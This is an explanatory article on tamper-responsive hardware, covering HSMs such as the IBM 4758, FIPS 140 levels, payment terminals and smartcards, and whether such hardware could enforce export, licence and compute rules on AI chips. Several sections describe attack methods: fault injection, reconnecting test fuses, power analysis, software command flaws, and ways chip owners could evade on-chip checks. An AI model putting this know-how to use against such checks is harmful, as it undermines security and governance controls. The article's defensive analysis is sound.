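# Tamper-responsive hardware and the enforcement of rules on AI chips

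## What tamper response is and what compute governance asks of it

Tamper-responsive hardware is equipment that senses a physical attack on itself and reacts automatically, usually by erasing the secret keys it holds and sometimes by disabling itself. Banks use it to guard the keys that protect customers' PINs, and designers of nuclear weapons and treaty-monitoring equipment have long used it or similar technology. In the 2020s, several groups of researchers proposed putting it on AI accelerators, the chips (mostly data-centre GPUs) that train and run AI models. They want to stop owners from removing rules built into the chips.

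The proposals belong to compute governance, which means making and enforcing rules on AI through the chips it needs. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset across the world in minutes, but only one party can hold a physical chip at a time, and very few companies can make advanced ones. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected.

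Rules on AI chips become hard to enforce after delivery, because the chips then sit on the premises of the party that must follow the rules. An export licence may forbid a buyer to ship a chip onward, a treaty may cap the size of a training run, and a domestic law may require a company to report one. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. According to CNAS, neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way at the time to find out who held a chip once it had left the country.

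A court can fine a company within its reach, but it can do little about a foreign buyer who has already closed the shell company, and less about a state. Moving some of the enforcement into the hardware is meant to address this gap. O'Gara and colleagues point out that this changes what chip security has to do, because much of the field developed to protect users' data from other people, and here the user may be the attacker.

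### Four protections on one simple device

*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes a simple example of tamper response, the Visa security module, which banks used to generate and check PINs. The module was basically a safe with a microcomputer inside. Opening the lid triggered switches that cut power to the memory, which erased the keys.

The walls of the safe provide *tamper resistance* by making the device hard to open or alter. The lid switches provide *tamper detection* by sensing an attack while it happens. Cutting the power is the *tamper response*, the automatic reaction to the attack. *Tamper evidence* means traces that an inspector can find afterwards, and the safe would need another part to provide it, such as a seal across the lid. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, Weingart's survey from 2000, mentions a white paint that bleeds red when someone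 cuts or scratches it. The safe's walls also mark the module's *security boundary*, the physical limit inside which the protection holds. On an AI accelerator, designers could draw that boundary around the chip, the board, the server or the whole rack.

Weingart compares tamper resistance to a bank vault and tamper response to a burglar alarm. A vault only slows a burglar down, and if the burglar repairs the hole neatly, the owner may never learn of the loss. An alarm suits small devices because it does not need thick walls, but a device standing alone cannot count on a guard arriving, so it has to destroy the secret itself. Tamper evidence does not stop an attack, and it works only if someone inspects the device regularly. Weingart therefore recommends putting a tamper-evident layer over the other defences, so that regular audits can catch a days-long attack before it is finished.

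This erasure is called *zeroization*. The US standards agency, NIST, defines it as destroying a key so that nobody can recover any information about its value. Marking the memory as free would not meet this definition.

None of these terms means that a measure will stop every attacker. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it makes an attack too expensive for some of the relevant attackers, and "tamper-proof" only if it defeats all of them, given their capabilities and budgets. Proposals for AI chips often use "tamper-proof" to describe a goal. The Visa module certainly did not meet that standard. Anderson and Kuhn write that a service engineer could have extracted the keys in two visits, and that banks accepted this because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and controlled the visits. They think the most important factor is whether the opponent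 can get unsupervised access to the device. An AI company or a government running chips in its own data centre has that access from the first day.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

A device that signs messages holds two very large numbers, a private key that should never leave the device and a public key that anyone may have. The device uses the private key and the message to compute another number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Changing one character of the message breaks the match, and nobody can feasibly compute a valid signature without the private key.

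*Attestation* is a signed statement by a device about what it is and what software it runs. Typically, the manufacturer records the chip's public key in advance. A verifier, such as a regulator or a customer, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its own firmware, signs the fingerprint together with the random number, and returns the result. The verifier checks the signature against the recorded public key and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an earlier answer.

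All of this depends on the *root of trust*, the small part of the device that holds its private identity key. An owner who could read that key could sign anything as if it came from the chip. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of location checks, where someone with a copy of the key in one country could respond to checks meant for a chip in another. Tamper response is meant to destroy the key before anyone can read it.

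A regulator can also sign a licence for the chip to check, using the regulator's public key, which the manufacturer has stored inside the chip. This key is not secret, but the owner could defeat the check by replacing the key or altering the circuit that does the checking. Erasing the chip's secrets does not by itself prevent either.

### Protecting a secret and enforcing a rule

For a bank, zeroization solves the problem of theft, because it erases the keys the thief wanted and leaves only hardware of little use to him. The bank also wants the mechanism to work because, as Anderson and Kuhn explain, the module let a bank tell a customer who disputed a withdrawal that none of its staff had access to the PIN.

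The owner of an AI accelerator who wants to break a rule wants to use the chip's computing power. If the chip uses its identity key only to sign statements, and opening the enclosure erases that key, the chip can no longer sign anything but still multiplies matrices at full speed. The owner can then break the rule even though the tamper response worked as designed.

Erasing a key therefore enforces a rule only if the chip cannot do useful work without the key, or if someone notices that the chip has stopped responding and acts on it.

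Designers can build the dependence into the chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest erasing a key that the GPU needs to boot. They also list harsher responses, such as blowing fuses on the chip, deleting the calibration data that its input and output circuits need, or physically destroying the silicon. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a sealed enclosure holding the accelerator and a supervising processor, and their design separates the two purposes. Tampering always wipes the key that signs claims, while permanently disabling the accelerator is optional. Disabling it is riskier because a tamper response can also go off when nobody is attacking (a *false trigger*). A manufacturer might be able to issue a new key to a healthy chip, but a chip with thousands of blown fuses would have to be scrapped.

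Relying on somebody to notice tampering requires a record of who holds which chip, a body that queries the chips, and a penalty that the owner would mind. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) therefore pairs its on-chip mechanisms with ownership tracking and, where needed, physical inspections. Silence is also hard to interpret, because accelerators and network parts in large clusters fail often enough that a missing answer may mean only a dead board. A regulator could assume the worst about every silent chip, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest for location answers that arrive too slowly to rule out a forbidden country. That policy is workable for a company that fears fines or needs next year's chips, but it gives little leverage over a government that has decided to abandon an agreement.

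One governance proposal does fit the bank's pattern. Petrie and colleagues propose letting a developer encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that only particular devices can decrypt them. If an attacker opens such a device to steal the model, erasing the decryption key keeps the weights secret.

### The rules that governance proposals want enforced

Under most of the proposals, the hardware would support one or more of five rules. The table shows how each rule would work and what would happen if tampering erased the signing key and did nothing else.

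| Rule | What the hardware would do | Effect of erasing only the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Location: the chip stays out of certain countries | Sign replies to timed queries from servers in known places | The replies stop and the chip keeps computing |
| Licence expiry: the chip runs only while authorised | Check a signed licence, count the work done, then slow down or stop | None, unless the chip also needs the erased key to run |
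| Cluster size: only so many chips may work together | Check the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them | Intact chips reject it, but it can still work alone |
| Training compute: no model exceeds a set number of operations | Count operations and sign the count | The chip's work disappears from the signed total |
| Truthful reporting: claims about data, methods or safety tests are correct | Sign measurements of the workload | The chip can no longer back any claim |

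In the right-hand column, only the cluster rule can be enforced on its own, because the neighbouring chips enforce it. The other four rules need either the chip to stop working or an authority to act.

The location rule addresses smuggling most directly. A reply cannot travel faster than light, so its delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. CNAS notes that this can show a chip is outside China without revealing exactly where it is. Licences are more general. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a licence would authorise a fixed amount of computational work, after which the owner would need a new one. A regulator could therefore stop a smuggled chip by declining to renew its licence, without having to find the chip or send it a command.

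A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a precedent for limits on training compute by requiring developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Petrie and colleagues would have the chips add up their counts and sign a statement that a model stayed below some threshold, without giving the exact figure or other technical details. The total can mislead if the owner leaves some chips out, even when it is accurate for every chip included. This is one reason, apart from any wish to limit a cluster's size, that O'Gara and colleagues want verifiable information about which chips it contains.

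The rules also differ in how many breaches they can tolerate. If a state defeats the licence check on 1% of its chips, it gains unlicensed use of only that 1%. A limit on cluster size might fail at the same breach rate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could bridge clusters that are supposed to be separate, so the owner might escape the limit at a fraction of the cost of tampering with every chip.

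### Three classes of attacker

Whether any of this holds depends on who is attacking. In 1991 Abraham and colleagues, in a paper on IBM's Transaction Security System, a range of security products, sorted attackers into three classes, which Anderson and Kuhn reproduce:

- **Class I, clever outsiders**, are often very intelligent but know too little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit a weakness that already exists.
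- **Class II, knowledgeable insiders**, have specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often highly sophisticated tools.
- **Class III, funded organisations**, can assemble teams of specialists with the most advanced tools, analyse the system in depth and design sophisticated attacks. They may recruit Class II insiders.

According to Rae and Wildman's *A Taxonomy of Attacks on Secure Devices* (2003), the IBM paper argued that the system should withstand outsiders and insiders but need not withstand funded organisations. That was reasonable for a commercial product, but compute governance has to defend against funded organisations, which include states and any company that can fill a data centre with accelerators. The US National Research Council, in *High-grade Threats* (1991), judged it impossible to guarantee a system against an adversary able and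 motivated to organise an attack as an industrial enterprise. More recently, CNAS found that the kind of commercial security hardware the proposals build on is not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Besides its budget, a state has the advantage of owning many chips to experiment on. A thief with one stolen security module gets one attempt, because tripping a sensor erases the key. A state that owns thousands of accelerators can sacrifice a few hundred to learn how the protection works, with no guards to avoid and no deadline except the chips' obsolescence. What its engineers learn may then lead to a *class break*, an attack that can be repeated at low cost on every device of the same type. If finding the method costs $20 million, the thief spends that much on one device, while a state with 20,000 accelerators spends $1,000 on each, plus the labour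 of opening them. That total is small compared with the price of a data-centre GPU.

Designers can make tampering more laborious. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using packaging materials that are hard to work with, so that altering chips on an industrial scale stays expensive, and varying the designs, so that one method works on only a fraction of the chips. They also think the chips' short life would help to some extent. With accelerators lasting around three years, or a new generation arriving every two, attackers would have to start again each time, provided the manufacturer had fixed the old weakness.

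It also matters whether the attacker minds being caught. CNAS distinguishes minimally adversarial settings, where attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery, from covertly adversarial ones, where they will spend a great deal but still want to stay hidden, and openly adversarial ones, where they spend heavily and do not care about being discovered. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be enough where occasional inspections are possible, which covers many companies and perhaps some governments that value an agreement. If an openly adversarial state tampers with its chips, other governments may find it useful to learn of this from a broken seal or a missing attestation, but the chips keep working unless the tamper response has disabled them.

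## Hardware security modules and payment terminals

In August 1997 IBM began selling the IBM 4758, a *hardware security module* (HSM), which is a sealed computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without revealing them. The 4758 was a card that plugged into a server, and it erased its keys and stopped working when someone broke into it. Its engineers published far more about it than makers of security hardware usually do. IBM has kept developing the line, and a descendant, the IBM 4770, was going through US government certification in November 2026.

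Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, describe a problem close to the one in compute governance. Some computation has to run on a distant machine whose holder would profit from interfering with it. One of their examples is electronic cash. Each customer's digital wallet stores a signing key and a balance, which the customer has an obvious motive to increase. An AI accelerator that counts down the work left on a licence would be in a similar position. But the wallet is easier to protect, because other wallets will refuse its money once the key is gone, whereas an accelerator without its key may still compute.

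### From a breach to an erased key

The 4758 contained a 66 MHz 486 processor, a common PC chip of the early 1990s, along with circuits for fast encryption and several kinds of memory. IBM put the keys in static RAM, which keeps its contents only while it has power, and added a battery so that the keys would survive when the server was off. The device could store larger files in encrypted form in ordinary flash memory. Erasing the small battery-backed memory destroyed the key to those files, making them unreadable.

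IBM folded a mesh of conductors around the whole package in several flexible layers. It brought a thin cable out between the folds, because an ordinary connector would have left a gap, and then embedded everything in resin. The conductors were non-metallic and closely resembled the resin, so an attacker would struggle to find them, or to remove the resin without damaging them. An attacker also had to get through several layers in a row, while the layers already passed might still be active.

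An intrusion sets off the following sequence:

1. A drill or blade breaks a conductor in the mesh, joins two of them, or changes how well they conduct.
2. A monitoring circuit registers the change. It runs all the time, on the battery if the card has no other power.
3. The circuit connects the memory's power line to ground. At the same moment it electrically isolates the data, address and control lines, so that no current can reach the memory through them.
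4. The memory loses the keys.
5. The circuit holds the rest of the card in reset, which stops the processor.

Smith and Weingart preferred to erase the memory with a simple electrical cut-off that does not involve the processor. A program that overwrites the memory would need the processor, which might stop working before the overwriting was complete.

The last step, a reset signal, stops the processor without damaging it, so someone who had already opened the package could in principle salvage the chip. IBM had little reason to worry about this, since anyone could buy a 486 cheaply. The owner of an AI accelerator would want the processor itself, which is why there are proposals to blow fuses or destroy the silicon.

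An attacker could also try to preserve the memory during a break-in. According to Smith and Weingart, static RAM can keep its data at low temperatures even after its power line is grounded, and ionizing radiation can have the same effect. A bit that holds one value for a long time can leave a lasting imprint. The card therefore had sensors for cold and radiation that triggered the erasure early, and its software periodically inverted the stored data to prevent imprinting.

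These sensors had to distinguish attacks from everyday events such as a power cut. Weingart (1999), in *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*, lists two ranges each for voltage and temperature. The card resets if either leaves its operating range, and treats the condition as an attack if either reaches the range where damage could occur. The table combines his list with the thresholds in the longer paper.

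| Condition | Reaction of the IBM 4758 |
|---|---|
| Mesh cut, shorted or altered | Erase keys |
| Supply voltage too low to operate | Hold in reset until it recovers |
| Supply voltage above the guaranteed limit | Erase keys |
| Temperature above the operating limit | Hold in reset |
| Temperature above the storage limit | Erase keys |
| Temperature below a preset level | Erase keys |
| Significant ionizing radiation | Erase keys |
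| Battery low | Give a warning |
| Battery failed | Erase keys |

The IBM 4758's tamper monitoring ran on a battery and had to use very little power, because the card might spend months on a shelf. A clumsy battery change or a cold warehouse could wipe a card that no one had tampered with. Some enclosures proposed for AI accelerators would not need a battery.

Smith and Weingart considered issuing new keys to cards that had erased their secrets by mistake, and called the problem "basically unsolvable". The secrets in the protected memory were the only reliable difference between a genuine card and a modified one. Once those secrets are gone, a dedicated attacker can examine every remaining feature of a genuine card and build a copy that passes as genuine. The engineers designed a way to revive a card, with a new certificate warning that its history was uncertain, but IBM's support team decided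 not to offer it. A regulator of AI chips would have the same choice. Issuing new keys to returned chips would give modified chips a way back into the trusted population, and refusing would make every false trigger permanent.

Smith and Weingart had similar doubts about tamper evidence. They feared that an attacker could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. They added that the user might be the attacker and would be unlikely to report the damage, while a manufacturer with the skill to find it might not want to be liable for missing it. Their concerns are a problem for the CNAS suggestion that seals and occasional inspections could be enough against owners who want to stay hidden, since those owners have the strongest reason to reassemble a device carefully. However, Smith and Weingart were judging commercially feasible seals of the 1990s, and a government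 inspectorate could spend more on seals and inspections.

### What FIPS 140 Level 4 requires

IBM needed someone else to confirm that all this worked. The usual yardstick is FIPS 140, the US government's standard for hardware and software that handles cryptographic keys. It has four levels, with these main physical requirements:

- Level 1 requires ordinary production-grade components, and pure software can qualify.
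- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as a seal or coating.
- Level 3 requires a hard coating or strong enclosure, and the device must erase its keys if someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 requires a complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys immediately.

A Level 3 device must react when its lid opens, but its walls may be just hard material. Level 4, the highest level, also requires the device to detect attacks through its walls, such as drilling. Most buyers choose a level below 4. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a security vendor's guide, describes Level 3 as the common choice for HSMs that guard the signing keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities.

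Under FIPS 140-2, the version in force from 2001, a Level 4 envelope had to detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding and dissolving deep enough to reach the keys. The device also had to stay secure under extreme voltages and temperatures. A maker could meet this requirement with sensors that shut the device down or erased its keys, or by having a laboratory show that the device stayed secure when tested from −100 to +200 °C. The maker also had to supply a formal model of the device's security rules and explain how the real design matched it. FIPS 140-3, the current version, makes the sensors mandatory at Level 4. It also requires protection against *fault injection*, which means disturbing a device so that it makes an error useful to the attacker.

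When Smith and Weingart revised their paper in October 1998, no product had reached Level 4. Fortezza, a well-known US government cryptographic card, had reached only Level 2. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 then earned the first Level 4 certificate.

A certificate's overall level is the lowest level the product achieved in any area. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117*, a copy of the official record for a 4758 variant, lists Level 3 both overall and for physical security, although the product's module design and interfaces reached Level 4.

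The name on that record also includes "Miniboot Layers 0 and 1". Miniboot was the software that started the card and controlled what else it could load. A customer's application ran in a separate layer above the operating system, outside the scope of this certificate. A bank could therefore buy a validated card and run software on it that the validation did not cover.

A Level 4 rating is also not evidence of how well a device resists *side-channel attacks*, which extract a secret from its power use, timing or emissions. FIPS 140-2 put these attacks in a category called "mitigation of other attacks", and IBM's recent Level 4 certificates list that category as "N/A". This does not mean the cards are vulnerable. The 4758 had aluminium shielding and a power filter to reduce such leaks.

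A more basic limitation for compute governance is that the standard does not test whether the processor is still usable after the keys are erased, because this hardly matters to the customers NIST wrote it for.

### Level 4 products after September 2026

FIPS 140-2 has now reached the end of its life. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining validations under that version to its historical list. On that schedule, the main Level 4 products have all lost their active FIPS 140-2 certificates:

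| Product | FIPS 140-2 certificate | End of active status | Position under FIPS 140-3 in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4767 | #3164, Level 4 | Before September 2026 | Not among the modules shown in review |
| IBM 4769 | #4553, Level 4 | 21 September 2026 | Not among the modules shown in review |
| IBM 4770 | #4558, Level 4 | 21 September 2026 | Two versions in review |
| Private Machines ENFORCER R1 | #3932, Level 4 | 23 May 2026 | A successor, R2, entered the queue in 2025, outcome unclear |

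The dates for the two newer IBM cards come from NIST's *Certificate #4553* (2023) and *Certificate #4558*. NIST's *Certificate #3164* already had historical status before the general retirement. The May date for the server comes from *ENFORCER R1* on sec-certs, a site that archives certification records.

A product now needs a FIPS 140-3 certificate to hold Level 4, and it is unclear whether any product has one at that level. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 shows the two IBM 4770 entries under review and the u.trust Anchor CSe, an HSM from the German company Utimaco, at the stage where the laboratory answers NIST's comments. The list does not give the level each maker is seeking, but Utimaco says in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* that the CSe series is designed for Level 4 physical protection.

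The ENFORCER R2's status is less clear. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records it as awaiting review in September 2025, but it was not among the 172 modules that NIST displayed in late November 2026. It may have passed, Private Machines may have withdrawn it, or it may be one of nine entries that NIST did not display. NIST's separate list of products still at the testing laboratories includes nothing from the company either.

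Level 4 was rare even before the retirement. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of certificates from a large testing laboratory, has about 200 entries from mid-2022 to early August 2026, and only the IBM 4769 and 4770 are at Level 4. A lapsed certificate does not weaken a card that is already in a bank's server, but a government that wanted to require Level 4 for AI hardware now would have very few examples to cite, and perhaps none with a current certificate.

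The ENFORCER, made by the Brooklyn company Private Machines, is the closest of these products to a sealed data-centre computer. Its protected enclosure holds a server board, whereas IBM's modules are cards that sit inside an unprotected server. According to NIST's *Certificate #3932* (2021), a physical tamper event on the enclosure immediately erases the secrets inside. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a partner page for the related ENFORCER SRX1, advertises it as the world's first "cloud-ready" server certified at Level 4 and says outsiders cannot reach the data or computation even with physical access. These are marketing claims, but the certificate confirms that an independent laboratory tested a whole computer in such an enclosure.

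The ENFORCER is still very different from an AI server. The hardware versions on its certificate have codes that match small Supermicro motherboards with low-power processors. A server with eight data-centre GPUs can draw about ten kilowatts, all of which has to leave through the enclosure as heat. The ENFORCER was also certified to manage encryption keys for its users, which banks need more than regulators do.

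### An attack through the software

The best-known successful attack on the IBM 4758 left its enclosure intact. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted secret keys from a card running IBM's own banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA). The university's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes their work. 3DES, or Triple DES, was the encryption method that banks used to protect PINs.

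The attack needed an insider with about twenty minutes of access to the card and permission to use one of its key-handling commands. It also needed a standard circuit board that cost about $1,000, and roughly two days of computing. It yielded keys that the card was supposed to keep secret from everyone, including the bank's own staff. The sensors did not react because the card was at a normal temperature and voltage, its mesh was intact, and it was carrying out commands that its software allowed. The Cambridge pages report "no known attack" on the card's physical protection.

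Smith and Weingart had expected some applications to contain flaws. They added hardware locks to keep a faulty application away from the card's identity key and startup software, so that IBM could always recover the card. These locks could not stop an application from revealing keys it was responsible for. CCA held the keys the bank cared about, so a flaw in CCA was enough to expose them.

IBM fixed the flaw with a software update, whereas a weakness in the mesh would have meant replacing the cards. Until customers installed the update, the attack was a class break: any insider with the right permission could use it on any card running the vulnerable version. An attack of this type would be very attractive to a state that otherwise needs days of skilled labour to open each accelerator.

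The bank insider's position also resembles that of an AI chip's owner. The bank could limit who had permission to use the sensitive command and watch them use it, but the chip's owner is its main authorised user and can send it any permitted command as often as he likes, with nobody watching. If the chip's firmware counts operations or checks licences, he can spend years looking for a sequence of permitted commands that produces a wrong count. A sealed enclosure does not prevent this. Designers can make such flaws less likely by keeping the rule-checking software small and separate from everything else, which is difficult in a chip whose customers expect frequent software updates.

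### What an unbroken enclosure proves

In the nearly thirty years since IBM started selling the 4758, nobody appears to have published a break of its enclosure or its successors'. The cards protect keys that criminals would pay a lot for, and researchers who wanted to defeat one found it easier to go through the software. A clever outsider with modest equipment therefore probably cannot get through the mesh cheaply.

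The card's designers claimed less for it than some later admirers did. IBM (2000) described the second model as keeping its secrets "despite most foreseeable physical or logical attack", which allows that a few attacks might succeed. Smith and Weingart wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists and that physical security will remain a race between defender and attacker. They reported that they had failed to break their own design, but a team's own testing is weak evidence that its product is secure.

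The record is much weaker evidence about what a funded organisation could do. An intelligence agency or criminal group that had learned to open these cards would not publish the method, because it would want users to go on trusting the cards. The cards have also been kept in guarded computer rooms, so the absence of known thefts is due to the guards as well as the mesh.

Secrecy about the design makes the evidence harder to interpret. IBM's public security policy for the 4770 is labelled "non-proprietary", and the detailed drawings and the laboratory's full test report are not public. Few independent researchers can therefore judge how strong the enclosure is, and those who want to try must buy expensive cards and destroy them, which a state can afford to do. If the secrecy has deterred academics but not states, the published record will make the enclosure look more secure than it is.

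A better test would be for a government to buy a few dozen cards, give a well-equipped national laboratory the design documents and a year to break them, and publish the result. No such result is public for any Level 4 device. Until one is, the lack of a known break supports confidence that these devices resist criminals with limited time and money, but leaves largely open whether they would resist a state.

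### Payment terminals

Payment terminals have a worse public record than HSMs and work under worse conditions. A terminal has to be cheap enough to put at every till, so a country may have hundreds of thousands of them. Shop staff, customers, cleaners and people posing as repairmen can all get near one. Like an HSM, a terminal should erase its keys if someone opens it, but nobody can guard every terminal.

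In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), a team at Cambridge, examined two payment terminal models widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed the industry's security evaluation, but the team showed that an attacker with only basic technical skills, inexpensive equipment and a short time with either terminal could record customers' card details and PINs.

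The attack exposed the communication between the terminal and the customer's card, not the terminals' own keys. As the University of Cambridge project page explains, the card sends its details to the terminal, and the terminal sends the PIN to the card for checking. Neither message was encrypted. The tamper sensors mostly worked as their designers intended, but the terminals' physical protection did not adequately cover the connection to the card, so the attacker could record both messages without triggering the erasure. The recorded data was enough to make a counterfeit magnetic-stripe card and use it with the correct PIN at machines that did not check the chip.

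Encrypting the PIN on its way to the card would have removed the need to shield that connection so carefully, but British banks had mostly issued cheaper cards that could not decrypt it. Better shielding would have made up for the missing encryption. Drimer and colleagues therefore blamed the way the designers had combined cryptographic, physical and procedural protection, rather than any single part. A security boundary around an AI accelerator could fail in a similar way. Its sensors may fully protect the identity key but leave exposed a connection whose signals the owner can read or change to get around the rule.

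In *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) blamed the certification process as much as the terminals for the security failures. The manufacturer of a terminal typically chose the laboratory and paid for the evaluation, so a laboratory known for finding many faults could expect to lose business to a more lenient one. Cardholders depended most on the result, but they had no say in the choice of laboratory and could end up paying for a fraud if the bank insisted that its system was secure.

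It was also hard to find out what the evaluation had involved. APACS, the British banks' trade body for payments, said that the terminals had been evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing security products. But evaluation was not the same as formal certification, and the reports remained secret. In November 2007 the Cambridge team told the industry about the weaknesses, and in February 2008 it sent questions to APACS, Visa, both manufacturers and GCHQ, the British intelligence agency responsible for the national Common Criteria scheme. Ingenico did not reply.

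FIPS 140 creates some of the same incentives, since the manufacturer hires the accredited laboratory that submits the report to NIST. The government reviews each report as a safeguard, and the Level 4 requirements are far stricter than those for a cheap terminal. Even so, a certificate shows only that a product met a list of requirements when it was tested. The two terminals met theirs, but the attack used a path that the evaluation had left open. If a chipmaker chose and paid the laboratory that certified its AI accelerators, a foreign government relying on the certificate would have good reason to ask for its own tests.

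The payment industry has tightened its rules since then. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded, took over approving terminals and in 2010 combined its requirements into one standard for all point-of-sale devices. That version added optional requirements for encrypting card data as soon as the terminal reads it. The standard covers the chip-card reader as well as the keypad. It rates attacks by the time, expertise, knowledge and equipment they require. Approvals expire, so manufacturers eventually stop selling new terminals with old designs. Version 6, published in 2020, also limited firmware approvals to three years.

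Since 2015 the industry's data security standard has also required merchants to keep an up-to-date list of their terminals, inspect them regularly for tampering or substitution, and train staff to recognise suspicious behaviour. These rules resemble the ownership records and inspections that CNAS wants for AI chips. But shopkeepers usually have no wish to steal from their customers, so they can be trusted to inspect their own terminals. If the owner of an AI data centre were the suspected attacker, the inspectors would have to come from outside.

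## Smartcards and pay-television cards

A smartcard is a plastic card containing a one-chip computer that protects secret keys. It does some of the same work as an HSM, but it is far cheaper and is held by people its issuer cannot supervise. Bank cards and phone SIMs are smartcards, and so were the cards that satellite broadcasters supplied in the 1990s to unlock the channels each subscriber had paid for.

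An HSM such as the IBM 4758 powers its sensors with a battery, but a smartcard usually has no battery and draws power from the reader. Its sensors don't work when it is outside a reader, but its keys remain in memory that keeps its contents without power. Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999) point out in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* that an attacker can so disable the erasing mechanism before switching the card on. They rated zeroization highly effective in battery-backed modules like IBM's, but did not think it feasible in a card at the time. They saw "no really effective short-term protection" against a carefully planned attack with the best laboratory tools.

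### Defences that work without a battery

Some card makers cover the chip's circuits with a mesh of fine wires, and the chip checks the mesh while it has power. Kömmerling and Kuhn thought a good mesh could make manual attacks rather difficult, but the meshes they examined had surprising flaws. On one chip, an extension of the data lines ran several micrometres beyond the protected area. The most serious flaw was that a breach only set a flag in the chip and left the erasing to the card's software. A common type of attack already stopped the processor from running that software normally, so the flag had no effect. IBM had avoided this problem by making the 4758's erasing circuit independent of the processor.

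Other sensors react to light, voltage or clock speed, and they have to tolerate ordinary use. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of cards with a sensor for an abnormally slow clock, since slowing the clock would help an attacker follow a program one step at a time. But the clock also fluctuates wildly when a card powers up, and this caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the sensor. Application programmers could still turn it on, but few bothered. False alarms would give the operator of an AI data centre a similar reason to want sensors switched off or made less sensitive.

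Kömmerling and Kuhn suggested making the card's normal operation depend on its sensors. In their design for a clock sensor, the card deliberately trips the sensor every time it starts, and the processor cannot run unless the sensor responds. An attacker who cut out the sensor would therefore disable the chip. An AI accelerator that needs a protected key to boot follows the same principle.

Manufacturers also tried to make their chips hard to understand. Some scrambled the wiring between memory and processor, but Kömmerling and Kuhn found mostly simple rearrangements that were easy to spot. Factory testing requires circuits that give access to the whole chip, and manufacturers commonly disabled these by blowing a fuse before sale. Attackers reconnected the fuses and used the test circuits to read out the memory. Proposals to disable a tampered accelerator by blowing fuses could have the same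 weakness, although repairing thousands of fuses would take far more work than repairing one.

Software can also add some protection. A card can insert random delays, so an attacker does not know when a sensitive step will happen. Designers of pay-television cards stored many keys and variants of the encryption method in each card and switched between them every few weeks. The card did not read the next variant from memory until the broadcaster sent a signed message, so an attacker who recorded the card's activity in one month did not learn the next month's secrets.

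### Invasive, fault and side-channel attacks

*Invasive* attacks open the chip's package and work directly on its circuits. According to Kömmerling and Kuhn, they take hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory but need little prior knowledge of the chip. In 1999 a complete workstation for probing circuits cost tens of thousands of dollars, though a patient attacker could assemble one from second-hand parts for under $10,000. Attacking more advanced chips required a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and redraw a chip's wiring. Anderson and Kuhn put the price of one at several million dollars in 1996. By 1999 Kömmerling and Kuhn put it at less than half a million, and companies around the world rented out time on these machines for a few hundred dollars an hour.

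Fault injection usually leaves the chip undamaged. In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn described how a very brief disturbance of a card's power or clock could make its processor execute the wrong instruction. Attackers often target the instruction that checks a password or an access right. The card then accepts a request it should have refused, and the attacker does not need to extract any secret from the chip. A licence check on an AI accelerator is a similar decision, so erasing keys in response to tampering would help only if a sensor detected the disturbance. Anderson and Kuhn found that the voltage sensors in many devices did not react to very short disturbances, because the device makers wanted to avoid false alarms.

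Smartcards are especially exposed to this because the reader supplies both their power and their clock. Larger modules can have their own clocks, filters and batteries.

Side-channel attacks observe a card's operation without interfering with it. In June 1998 Kocher (1998) announced that his company had tested a large number of smartcards and found all of them vulnerable to analysis of their power use. He said he believed no card on the market was immune. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published the full account, *Differential Power Analysis*, in 1999, by which time they had extracted keys from almost 50 products. Suitable measuring equipment cost less than $400.

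Power analysis works because the power a chip draws depends slightly on the data it is handling. Some of the resulting differences in power are visible in a single recording. Others are far smaller than the random noise, and *differential power analysis* finds them by averaging over many operations, which cancels most of the noise and leaves the effect of the key. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so if a designer halves the signal, the attacker needs about four times as many recordings, which may only mean waiting longer.

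Shielding and added noise both raise that number. Kocher and colleagues thought aggressive shielding could make an attack infeasible, but would add significantly to a device's cost and size. They considered the only reliable solution to be cryptography that stays secure even when the hardware leaks a little information. For example, a device can change its key after every transaction so that an attacker cannot combine recordings. They also warned that several vulnerable products had passed security reviews.

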